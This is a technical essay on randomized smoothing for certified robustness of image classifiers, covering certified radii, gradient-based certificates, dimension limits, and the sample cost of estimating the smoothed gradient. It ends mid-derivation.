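# Estimating the gradient of a smoothed classifier: sample cost in high dimension and cheaper substitutes in robustness certification

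## Randomized smoothing, its certificates and its gradient

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers come with a proof of stability. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. Many defences have only been tested against known attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical guarantee that no attack can change the answer with an alteration below a stated size.

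Smoothing obtains that guarantee by running the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and taking a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small shift of the input cannot overturn it. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best guarantee that the vote share alone can support. The procedure uses only the network's answers, so it works with networks of any size and design. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution images from ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

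### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

An input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension: 3,072 for a small colour image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet. Fix one class. The base classifier f returns 1 when the original model assigns an input to that class and 0 when it does not. The smoothed classifier is the average of those answers over noise,

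g(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent in each coordinate. The number σ is the noise level. The value of g at x for the most likely class is the top-class probability, p. (Cohen and colleagues use the letter g for the winning class itself, but derivatives require the probability.) As long as g stays above one half, no other class can win the vote. A certified radius is therefore a distance R such that g(x + δ) exceeds one half for every perturbation δ of Euclidean length below R.

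Cohen and colleagues proved that

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

is such a radius, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. At p = 0.9 the radius is 1.28σ, at p = 0.99 it is 2.33σ, and at p = 0.5 it is zero.

To prove the certificate, we find the worst base classifier f consistent with p. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ. We know that f outputs 1 on a share p of the old cloud, and we want the smallest share of the new cloud on which it could output 1. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). This ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), and it grows as z moves in the direction of the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst f therefore outputs 1 on a half-space that lies against that direction, with its boundary perpendicular to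 δ. Since the half-space holds a share p of the old cloud, its boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Its share of the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p), the distance from x to the boundary.

No formula that uses only p can certify a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation there is a half-space classifier with the same p whose smoothed vote flips. But most networks are not half-spaces, and for a particular network the formula can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in one dimension. Let f answer 1 everywhere except on an interval centered at zero, and choose the width so that the interval contains just under half of the noise when the noise is centered at zero. It contains less when the noise is centered anywhere else, so the smoothed classifier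 answers 1 at every point. Yet at zero p is barely above one half, and the certified radius can be made arbitrarily small.

Their experiments also suggest that real networks may be robust beyond the certified radius. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found a class-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a perturbation, so it is unclear how much of the gap is real robustness and how much is weakness in the attack.

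Raising σ enlarges R, but the extra noise also makes the image harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1.0 it was right on only 44%, though 12% now had a certified radius of at least 3.0. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by its whole range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. Training the base classifier to handle noise better can also enlarge R. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised the 49% to 56% this way without changing the certificate. A third option is to measure something about g besides p, which requires no change to the noise or the network.

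Any certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. All of its predictions are certified, though most are wrong. A prediction can also be certified when an attacker has already altered the input.

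### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so in practice the certificate uses a Monte Carlo estimate, obtained by random sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw N fresh copies (N is the sample budget, usually 100,000) and count how many the network assigns to that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count towards the class that won it, which may have won partly by chance.

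The count gives an estimate of p, but a certificate requires a lower bound on p that holds with high probability, which the Clopper–Pearson method provides. If k of the N copies received the class, the bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α. At any smaller p, such a count would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true p with probability at most α, the failure probability, and this holds for every N without a large-sample approximation. Replacing p with this bound in σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a radius that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound is below one half, the procedure abstains.

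Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same class and α is 0.001. The chance of a unanimous count is p to the power N, and setting this equal to α gives

lower bound on p = α^(1/N) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.8σ. This is the largest certified radius that this sample budget allows, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, which is consistent with the certified accuracy of zero that Cohen and colleagues report at radius 1.0 for that noise level.

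The largest certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Ten times as many samples raise it from 3.8σ to about 4.35σ, and certifying a radius of 4σ requires about 220,000 copies that all receive the same label. When the vote is less extreme, sampling reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if p were known to be exactly 0.99.

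This calculation does not depend on the input dimension d. Each noisy copy yields a single yes or no, and the accuracy of the estimated proportion depends on the number of copies. A larger image makes each run of the network slower, but 100,000 runs estimate p equally well at d = 3,072 and at d = 150,528.

### The gradient of the smoothed classifier

The smoothed gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of g's d partial derivatives at x. It points in the direction in which the vote share rises fastest, and its Euclidean length, the gradient norm, is the rate of that rise.

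The base classifier has no useful derivative of its own, since it jumps between 0 and 1 at its boundaries and is flat everywhere else. Differentiating the network by backpropagation, the usual way to get gradients in machine learning, is therefore no help. Averaging over Gaussian noise nevertheless makes g smooth. To see why, write w for the density of the noise and y = x + ε for the noisy copy:

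g(x) = ∫ f(y) w(y − x) dy.

The input x now appears only inside the density, and f merely multiplies it. Differentiating a Gaussian density with respect to its centre multiplies it by (y − x)/σ². Hence

∇g(x) = ∫ f(y) ((y − x)/σ²) w(y − x) dy = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ².

Salman and colleagues derive this identity from Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian averages, and note that it holds for classifiers that return only a label. In practice, one keeps the noise vectors from the runs that estimate p, replaces each vector for which f returned 0 with the zero vector, averages them all and divides by σ².

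Because the noise averages to zero, the gradient also equals −E[ε(1 − f(x + ε))]/σ². It points away from the errors, the noisy copies classified as some other class. The gradient is close to zero when the errors are spread evenly around x, because they cancel, and large when they all lie on one side.

How long it can be depends on p. The slope of g in a unit direction u is E[(u·ε) f(x + ε)]/σ². With the average of f held at p, this is largest when f answers 1 exactly where u·ε is largest, since moving any part of f's support to a point with a smaller u·ε lowers the sum. The maximiser is once again a half-space, and evaluating the integral over it gives

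‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Salman and colleagues prove this for σ = 1, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, state it for general σ. The maximum is about 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

This bound gives a second derivation of the certified radius. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(g(x)) is ∇g(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x))), so its length never exceeds 1/σ. Starting from Φ⁻¹(p), the function therefore cannot fall to zero, where g equals one half, within a distance shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The radius formula corresponds to the worst case, in which g falls as steeply as the bound allows along the whole path. A measured gradient norm below the maximum rules that case out. In the one-dimensional example above, the errors are symmetric around zero,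 so the gradient there is zero, whereas a half-space with the same p would have the steepest possible slope. Certificates that use p together with the gradient or its norm exploit this difference.

Names for the two kinds of certificate vary between papers, and "first-order" can mean either one. Levine and colleagues call the value-only certificate, computed from p alone, "first-order" because it rests on a bound on the slope of g, and the gradient-based certificate "second-order" because it rests on a bound on curvature. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, name certificates by the highest derivative measured, so they call the same two "zeroth-order" and "first-order".

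### Two effects of dimension

High dimension troubles randomized smoothing in two separate ways, and the phrase "curse of dimensionality" can refer to either.

One is a limit on the radii themselves, which depends on how one measures a perturbation and would remain even if p were known exactly. Two common measures are Euclidean length, written ℓ2, and the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞. Both are ℓq norms, in which a larger q puts more weight on the largest changes (papers usually write p for this exponent). A perturbation that changes every coordinate by r has an ℓ∞ size of r but a Euclidean length of r√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. In the example with σ = 0.25, the ceiling of 0.95 corresponds to a guarantee against changes of about 4.4 of the 255 brightness steps in every coordinate at once on a CIFAR-10 image, and about 0.6 of one step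 on an ImageNet image.

Changing the noise distribution does not solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for q above 2, and for a wide class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓq radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q). Gaussian noise already achieves that rate, up to a constant factor. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to every smoothing distribution, including schemes that choose a different distribution for each input. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that protecting every base classifier within a fixed ℓq radius requires noise whose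 variance grows at least like d^(1 − 2/q) in 99% of the pixels, eventually overwhelming the image. Yang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence, with some justification, because it constrains the noise and not the accuracy that a smoothed classifier can certify.

For Euclidean length the exponent 1/2 − 1/q is zero, so this limit disappears. Wu and colleagues bound the ℓ2 radius by 5/√d times a quantile of the noise's length. The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, so the two factors cancel and the bound is about 5σ at any dimension, which is already more than 100,000 samples can certify. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes this bound and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows, but that happens only if the total length of the noise is held fixed. There is little reason to fix it, because higher-resolution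 images tolerate more noise per pixel, as Cohen and colleagues observe. For instance, averaging a 224 by 224 image over blocks of four by four pixels gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise level.

Results of this kind apply only to certificates that use class probabilities alone, though *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) remarks that they make smoothing look like "a doomed method for high-dimensional learning problems". Mohapatra and colleagues show that the derivatives of g at a single point, taken to all orders, determine g everywhere, so a certificate that used them all would recover exactly the region in which g stays above one half. Nobody can measure infinitely many derivatives, but the theorem shows that the obstacle is the information the certificate uses, not the smoothing.

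The other effect of dimension is statistical. It already appears in the first derivative, and it arises for Euclidean perturbations as much as for any others. The gradient has d coordinates, and sampling adds error to each. When f(x + ε) = 1, a single term of the average, ε f(x + ε)/σ², has a length of about √d/σ, which is 55/σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 388/σ for an ImageNet image, while the true gradient is never longer than 0.40/σ. The number of samples needed to estimate the whole gradient therefore grows in proportion to d, though the number needed to estimate p does not grow with d. Salman and colleagues found that attacks on smoothed classifiers were weak when guided by this identity, and they suspected that the variance of the estimate was too high.

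## Proofs of how much a known gradient would enlarge a certificate

Estimating the gradient is worthwhile only if knowing it would enlarge the certificate. In 2020, Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra and colleagues concurrently worked out the best certificate when p and ∇g(x) are known exactly, and both arrived at the same Euclidean radius. This radius exceeds σΦ⁻¹(p) for every classifier except a half-space, but never by more than about 0.46σ. An exact gradient can enlarge the certificate far more against some other kinds of perturbation.

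### The worst classifier that fits the measurements

The proof extends the one for the value-only certificate. Mohapatra and colleagues put it in a general form. They consider all the base classifiers that agree with the measurements at x and, for each nearby point, find the smallest vote share that any of these classifiers would produce there. The certified region consists of all points where this share is above one half. These points are safe because the real classifier is one of the candidates.

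Each further measurement removes candidates, which can raise the smallest share and enlarge the region but never reduce either. How much the region grows depends on whether the measurement removes the worst candidates, meaning those that give the smallest share. When only p is known, the worst candidate is the half-space. Any gradient norm below the maximum rules it out, so the next step is to find the worst classifier that remains.

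Fix a unit direction u and a distance R, and let t be the position of a noisy copy along u, measured from x in units of σ. Averaging f over all the other coordinates changes neither p, nor the slope of g along u, nor the vote share at x + Ru. The problem is therefore one-dimensional, whatever the size of the image. Write r for R/σ. Moving the centre of the noise by R multiplies its density at t by exp(rt − r²/2), so the worst f minimises the average of

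f(t) exp(rt − r²/2),

subject to two constraints: the average of f(t) is p, and the average of t f(t) is σ times the slope along u. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimiser equals 1 wherever

exp(rt − r²/2) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂t

and 0 elsewhere, for some constants λ₁ and λ₂. The left side is a convex curve and the right side a straight line, and they cross at most twice. The worst f is therefore 1 on a single interval from a to b. In the full space this is a slab between two parallel planes perpendicular to u, with errors on both sides.

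The slope along u can be no lower than −‖∇g(x)‖, which it reaches when u points directly against the gradient. Putting that value into the constraints gives the certificate:

Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p

φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇g(x)‖

Φ(b − R/σ) − Φ(a − R/σ) = 1/2.

The first two equations determine the slab, and the third gives the distance at which its vote share falls to one half. They generally have no closed-form solution, but a simple numerical search solves them because the relevant quantities are monotonic. When the gradient norm reaches its maximum, a goes to minus infinity, the slab becomes a half-space, and R reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p).

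The certificate is tight, meaning that no proof can give a larger Euclidean radius from p and the gradient norm alone. For every possible pair of these values, there is a slab that has them and whose smoothed vote reaches one half at distance R.

### Why the norm is enough, and why a small one helps

A Euclidean ball contains perturbations in every direction, so its radius can be no larger than the certified distance in the most dangerous direction, which is opposite the gradient. Rotating the gradient rotates that direction too but doesn't change the distance. Anyone who wants only a Euclidean radius can therefore measure the gradient's length and ignore its direction.

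A smaller gradient norm gives a larger radius because it forces some of the errors to lie behind x, on the side opposite the attack. The total share of errors is fixed at 1 − p. If they all lie ahead of x, shifting the noise in the direction of the attack moves it toward all of them, and the norm is as large as it can be. If the norm is smaller, the same shift moves the noise away from the errors behind x. In the equations, lowering the norm moves the slab forward, so the attacker has to go further to leave it.

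When the norm is estimated from samples, a safe certificate must therefore use an upper confidence bound on it. Levine and colleagues write at one point that a lower bound suffices, but this appears to be a slip, since the sampling theorem they later prove bounds the norm from above.

Take p = 0.8 and σ = 1. Without the gradient, the radius is Φ⁻¹(0.8), or about 0.84. Suppose now that the gradient is exactly zero. The slab must be symmetric around x, with 0.1 of the noise beyond each face, which puts the faces at ±1.28. The radius then solves

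Φ(1.28 − R) − Φ(−1.28 − R) = 0.5,

which gives R ≈ 1.27. It is slightly less than the distance to the nearer face because the errors behind x still catch a little of the shifted noise. For a gradient norm of 0.14, half the maximum of 0.28, the slab runs from −1.68 to 1.02 and the radius is about 1.01. Halving the gradient from its maximum thus yields about 40% of the possible gain.

The same equations give the largest possible benefit at other values of p:

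| p | Radius from p alone (in σ) | Radius if the gradient is zero (in σ) | Gain (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |

The gain peaks at about 0.46σ, near p = 0.68. As a fraction of the original radius, it is very large just above p = 0.5 and shrinks steadily as p grows, to about 11% at p = 0.99. For the most confident predictions that 100,000 samples can certify, with p around 0.99993, a zero gradient would raise the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.98σ.

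Levine and colleagues explain why a zero gradient, though a strong condition, enlarges the certificate so little. The gradient is zero when two equal clumps of errors lie on opposite sides of x, just as it is when errors are spread thinly on all sides, and the certificate has to allow for the clumps. An attacker can then shift x towards one clump and run into half of the errors, whereas no single shift could run into many of them if they were spread thinly. The zero-gradient radius is therefore approximately the ordinary radius for a classifier with half as many errors, σΦ⁻¹((1 + p)/2). This approximation is close at p = 0.8, where it gives 1.28σ and the actual zero-gradient radius is 1.27σ. It is rougher at p = 0.6, where it gives 0.84σ and the actual radius is 0.68σ, because the errors behind x matter more.

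They call this "a fundamental negative result" because the bound is tight and the gain relatively small. That seems fair for inputs the network classifies confidently, but a little harsh for inputs it is unsure about. For those, a 50% larger radius is a real improvement, though it is only available if the input's gradient happens to be zero.

### A bound on curvature

The theorem also gives a lower bound on g between x and the edge of the certified region. With p = 0.8, σ = 1 and a zero gradient, the vote share half a unit from x is at least 0.75, whereas p alone guarantees only 0.63. Gaussian smoothing limits how quickly the slope of g can change. Near x, the new bound therefore falls with the square of the distance, while the old one falls in proportion to the distance. The new bound falls more slowly there because the effects of the slab's two faces initially offset each other.

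Levine and colleagues conclude from this that smoothing cannot approximate every function with a bounded rate of change. The function Φ⁻¹(g) never changes faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. A function that is flat at x and then drops at the full rate of 1/σ immediately beyond it also stays within this limit, but no smoothed classifier can turn that sharply.

The certificate requires g to stay above one half, but with more than two classes the winner can keep its lead with a smaller share. Applying the theorem to 1 − f gives an upper bound on a class's vote share instead of a lower bound. With exact values and gradients for every class, one could therefore certify the distance at which the winner's lower bound first meets a rival's upper bound. The comparison has to include every rival, because a third-place class with a steep gradient may overtake the runner-up. This multi-class certificate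 is valid but may not be tight, because a single classifier may not be able to contain the worst-case slabs for all the classes at once.

### Where the direction matters

The Euclidean radius discards most of what the gradient reveals, since it describes the certified region by its distance in the worst direction alone. Mohapatra and colleagues compute the region itself. The certified distance in a direction v depends on p, the gradient norm and the angle between v and the gradient. A candidate classifier must now match both the slope along v and the slope at right angles to it, and the worst one has a curved boundary. It returns 1 where

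exp(rt) ≤ c + a₁t + a₂s,

where t is the position along v, s is the position along the part of the gradient perpendicular to v, and the constraints determine c, a₁ and a₂. Directly against the gradient there is no perpendicular part. The term in s drops out, and the curved boundary becomes the two planes of the slab.

They prove that the certified distance never increases as v turns away from the gradient of g. The certified region is therefore symmetric around the gradient's axis, extending furthest in the direction of the gradient and least far in the opposite direction. They also prove that the region is convex.

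A simpler argument, which ignores the perpendicular slope and applies the slab theorem to the slope along v, shows how uneven the region can be. That slope is zero when v is at right angles to the gradient, so at p = 0.8 the certified distance in any such direction is at least 1.27σ, even if the distance directly against the gradient is only 0.84σ. In an image with thousands of coordinates, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the gradient.

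By convexity, these distances also give radii for other norms, because a convex region that contains the corners of a shape contains the whole shape. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, so each corner of an ℓ1 ball is a perturbation that changes a single coordinate by the full radius. The worst corner changes the coordinate in which the gradient is largest, so the relevant slope is the size of that entry, ‖∇g‖∞. If a CIFAR-10 gradient is spread evenly over its 3,072 coordinates, the largest entry is about 1/55 of the Euclidean norm. Even the simple slab argument then certifies an ℓ1 radius of about 1.26σ at p = 0.8, whatever the gradient norm, compared with 0.84σ from p alone.

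At the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate changes by the same amount, up or down. The steepest descent per unit of Euclidean length is therefore ‖∇g‖₁/√d, where ‖∇g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Mohapatra and colleagues call the resulting distance the ℓ∞ radius, but their derivation measures it in Euclidean length, so dividing it by √d gives the permitted change per coordinate.

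The same argument covers attacks confined to part of the image. For instance, an attacker who can alter only the red channel can lower the smoothed classifier's score no faster than the Euclidean length of the gradient's red entries. If that part of the gradient is short, the certificate against this attacker is larger than the general one.

Each of these radii depends only on p, the gradient's Euclidean norm, and the norm that gives the steepest slope available to the attacker, so none requires the whole gradient vector. But the Euclidean norm now plays the opposite role. For an ℓ1 certificate, it is safe to use an upper bound on ‖∇g‖∞ and a lower bound on ‖∇g‖₂, because a long gradient that is not closely aligned with any coordinate axis gives a larger radius.

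### The linear classifier

The extreme case is a classifier with one flat boundary, at distance D from x. The value-only certificate gives a Euclidean radius of exactly D, so no certificate can give a larger one. But this certificate covers only a ball that touches the boundary at one point, while every point on x's side of the boundary is safe.

With the gradient included, the certified region grows from the ball to the entire half-space. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this by showing that any classifier with the same p and the same gradient at one point must coincide with the half-space everywhere, except on a set of probability zero. A classifier that differs by more than that but has the same p must exclude some of the noise inside the half-space and include an equal share outside it. Every excluded point lies further along the gradient than every included point, so the classifier has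 a smaller slope in that direction.

The gain for each kind of attack depends on n, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary:

| Perturbation | Radius from p alone | Radius with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | D | D |
| ℓ1 | D | D/‖n‖∞ |
| ℓ∞ | D/√d | D/‖n‖₁ |
| Euclidean, red channel only | D | D divided by the length of n's red entries |

If n is spread evenly over all coordinates, the ℓ1 radius rises from D to D√d, which is 55 times as large on a CIFAR-10 image, while the ℓ∞ radius does not change. If n lies along a single coordinate, the ℓ∞ radius rises by a factor of √d and the ℓ1 radius does not change. If n is spread evenly across the three colour channels, the red-channel radius is √3D, or 1.73D.

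These figures are limits rather than forecasts, because a neural network is not linear. They explain why two papers with the same Euclidean theorem drew such different conclusions from it. Levine and colleagues considered the radius of a ball, which improves most when the gradient is zero and not at all when it is as steep as possible. Mohapatra and colleagues considered the whole region, whose volume grows without limit as the gradient approaches its maximum. Both are right, and which result matters depends on the attacker. The extra volume is valuable against an attacker who can change only some pixels or one colour, or who must keep the sum of all changes small, but it is worthless against one who can move in any direction, because that attacker will go straight down the gradient.

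### All derivatives together

The derivatives of every order at x together determine g completely. In the linear case, p and one derivative are enough.

Mohapatra and colleagues base their proof on the smoothness of the Gaussian density, since g(x + δ) depends on δ only through that density. The Taylor series of a Gaussian density converges for a shift of any size. Multiplying that series by f and integrating it term by term gives the Taylor series of g. This exchange of sum and integral is valid if the sum of the absolute values converges, which they verify one coordinate at a time. For shifts of up to R per coordinate, each term's bound is at most 2R/(σ√(k + 1)) times the one before, where k is the order of the derivative. The ratio tends to zero as k grows, however large R is. The Taylor series at x therefore equals g everywhere, so only one smoothed function has those derivatives at x.

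However, the theorem does not establish how much of the true region a certificate recovers with a given number of derivatives, and the Euclidean result shows that the first derivative can add very little.

Second derivatives would at least address the weakness that Levine and colleagues identified. The gradient is zero both when errors form two clumps on opposite sides of x and when they are spread around x on all sides. The second derivatives differ, because g curves sharply downwards along the line between the two clumps but only gently in each direction when the errors are spread out. The obstacle is the number of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, g has 3,072 first derivatives and about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it has about 11 billion distinct second derivatives.

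### Certificates for regression

A regression model returns a number, such as a person's estimated age, rather than a label, so its certificate guarantees that the smoothed output g(x + δ) stays within a chosen tolerance T of g(x). Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive such certificates from the variance C of the base model's outputs under noise and the gradient of the smoothed output, G = ∇g(x). If the outputs have no upper or lower limit, the certificate does not depend on their average, because adding a constant to every output leaves the differences between them unchanged.

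From the variance alone, the largest possible shift at distance R is √(C(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)). Setting it equal to T gives the radius

R = σ√(ln(1 + T²/C)).

With the gradient as well, the largest possible shift becomes

Δ(R) = √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R‖G‖.

The formula can be understood by splitting the base model into its best linear approximation under the noise and a remainder. The linear part has slope G and accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, and an attack can shift it by at most R‖G‖. The remainder has variance C − σ²‖G‖². The gradient gives no information about how the remainder behaves, so the formula has to cover the worst function with that variance, which grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. As in classification, the most dangerous directions lie along the gradient's axis, and the bound depends on the gradient only through its norm.

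Applied to the earlier classifier, the regression formulas give smaller radii than the classification formulas because they allow for functions with arbitrarily large outputs, which no classifier can produce. An f that returns 1 with probability p = 0.8 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.16, and its vote can fall by 0.3 before reaching one half. With σ = 1, the variance-only radius is 0.67, compared with 0.84 from the classification formula. Knowing that the gradient is zero raises these radii to 0.95 and 1.27, respectively.

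For models whose outputs lie between known limits −M and M, Zhang and Frank derive a tighter certificate. It also depends on the average output E, which determines how far the output can move in each direction. The worst function is an exponential curve minus a straight line, cut off at the two limits, and a numerical search finds its coefficients. The variance constraint has no effect if C is at least M² − E², the largest variance that the limits permit. In that case the worst function, like a classifier, jumps between −M and M.

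In classification, a smaller gradient norm always gives a larger radius, but in the regression formula, the bound on the shift rises over most of the norm's range and then falls. For example, with σ = 1 and C = 1, the norm can range from 0 to 1. For a perturbation of length 1, the largest possible shift is 0.85 when the norm is 0, 1.23 when it is 0.5, 1.31 when it is 0.76 and 1.00 when it is 1. At its peak, the bound equals the variance-only bound, so knowing that the gradient has that norm does not tighten it.

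The results differ because a different function has the steepest gradient in each setting. The half-space has the steepest gradient among classifiers with a given p, and it is also the least robust of them. For regression models with a given variance, the steepest gradient belongs to a linear function, which changes at the same rate everywhere and leaves no variance for a sudden jump.

For a tolerance of 1, the certified radius is 1.07 at a norm of 0, 0.89 at 0.5, 0.83 at 0.83, and back up to 1.00 at a norm of 1. An upper bound on the norm alone is therefore not safe. If the true norm is 0.83 and sampling yields an upper bound of 1, putting that bound into the formula would certify a radius of 1.00, but the true norm supports only 0.83. Zhang and Frank note in an appendix that the radius does not vary monotonically with the norm. They estimate both a lower and an upper bound, and use the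 norm between them that gives the smallest radius.

When the perturbation is short compared with the noise, the curve falls only over a narrow range. At R = 0.3σ, the bound rises until the norm reaches about 98% of its maximum, so an upper bound on the norm would be misleading only for a model that is almost perfectly linear under the noise. A guarantee that holds for every model still needs both ends of the interval.

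## Proofs of how many samples the whole gradient vector needs

The certificates above assume the gradient is known. In practice it has to be estimated from the same noisy copies used to estimate p, and the number of copies needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows in proportion to d. A plain average of the noise vectors achieves this rate. Without prior knowledge of the classifier, no other way of querying it improves on this rate by more than a constant factor.

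### The expected error of the average

Each noisy copy contributes ε f(x + ε)/σ² to the average. Because the noise has mean zero, subtracting a constant from f leaves the expected value unchanged, but it does change how widely the terms scatter. The constant ½ makes the calculation exact. One term is then

h = ε(f(x + ε) − ½)/σ².

Whatever the classifier answers, f − ½ is either +½ or −½, so the squared length of h is ‖ε‖²/(4σ⁴). The squared length of the noise is dσ² on average, so that of h is d/(4σ²). To get the expected squared distance between h and its mean, subtract the squared length of the mean, which is the gradient itself. Averaging n independent terms divides the result by n:

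expected squared error = (d/(4σ²) − ‖∇g(x)‖²)/n.

The first term grows with the size of the image, while the second never exceeds 0.16/σ². Nearly all of the error is therefore noise, and each coordinate contributes about 1/(4σ²n) to it.

Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) error must be a fraction r of the gradient's length, and the gradient is as long as possible, 1/(σ√(2π)) or about 0.40/σ. The required number of copies is then

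n ≈ πd/(2r²).

A 10% error requires 157d copies, or about 480,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 24 million for an ImageNet image. A gradient one tenth as long needs 100 times as many copies for the same relative error, or 48 million for CIFAR-10 and 2.4 billion for ImageNet. With the usual budget of 100,000 copies, the typical error on CIFAR-10 is 0.09/σ, or 22% of the largest possible gradient. On ImageNet it is 0.61/σ, or one and a half times the largest possible gradient, so the estimate is mostly noise.

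These figures are for p = 0.5. More confident predictions have shorter gradients, and ½ is a poor constant to subtract for them. The best constant is close to p, which can be estimated from a small separate batch. Subtracting it lowers each coordinate's variance from 1/(4σ²) to about p(1 − p)/σ². The table shows how many copies are needed to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the largest gradient possible at each p.

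| p | Largest gradient norm | Copies per coordinate, subtracting ½ | Copies per coordinate, subtracting p | CIFAR-10 total, subtracting p | ImageNet total, subtracting p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40/σ | 157 | 157 | 0.48 million | 24 million |
| 0.80 | 0.28/σ | 319 | 204 | 0.63 million | 31 million |
| 0.90 | 0.18/σ | 812 | 292 | 0.90 million | 44 million |
| 0.99 | 0.027/σ | 35,200 | 1,390 | 4.3 million | 210 million |

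These sample totals hold whatever the true gradient is, because the noise hardly depends on it. They are also the relevant totals for a Euclidean certificate, whose radius depends on how far the gradient norm lies below its maximum. The error only has to be small compared with that maximum, so a tiny gradient need not be measured to within 10% of its own length. The number of samples needed still rises with p, while the possible gain in radius shrinks once p is above about 0.7.

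### High confidence

A certificate may fail with probability at most α, typically 0.001, so it needs a bound on the probability of a large error, not just on the expected error. Markov's inequality gives such a bound from the expected squared error, but at α = 0.001 it would multiply the number of copies by 1,000. A bound that uses the fact that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, requires far fewer copies.

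Mohapatra and colleagues prove this for σ²h. In any fixed direction, its deviation from the mean satisfies the same exponential bound as a Gaussian with variance

k = σ²(1/4 + 3/√(8πe)) ≈ 0.61σ².

This is plausible because the component of σ²h in any direction is a Gaussian number multiplied by +½ or −½, so its absolute value is half that of the Gaussian number. Averaging n terms divides k by n.

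The obvious way to go from one direction to the whole vector is to bound each coordinate separately, allowing each a failure probability of α/d so that the total stays below α. Levine and colleagues reject this method in their work on the gradient norm because it adds a second dependence on d. For a 10% error on the largest possible gradient, the method requires 37 million copies on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 billion on ImageNet.

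Bounding the length of the error directly is better. Averaging the exponential bound over random Gaussian directions, a device that Mohapatra and colleagues use in another of their proofs, turns it into a bound on the squared length. The length then obeys the same tail bound as that of a Gaussian vector with variance k/n in every coordinate. With probability at least 1 − α, therefore,

‖estimate − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ 0.78(√d + √(2 ln(1/α)))/(σ√n).

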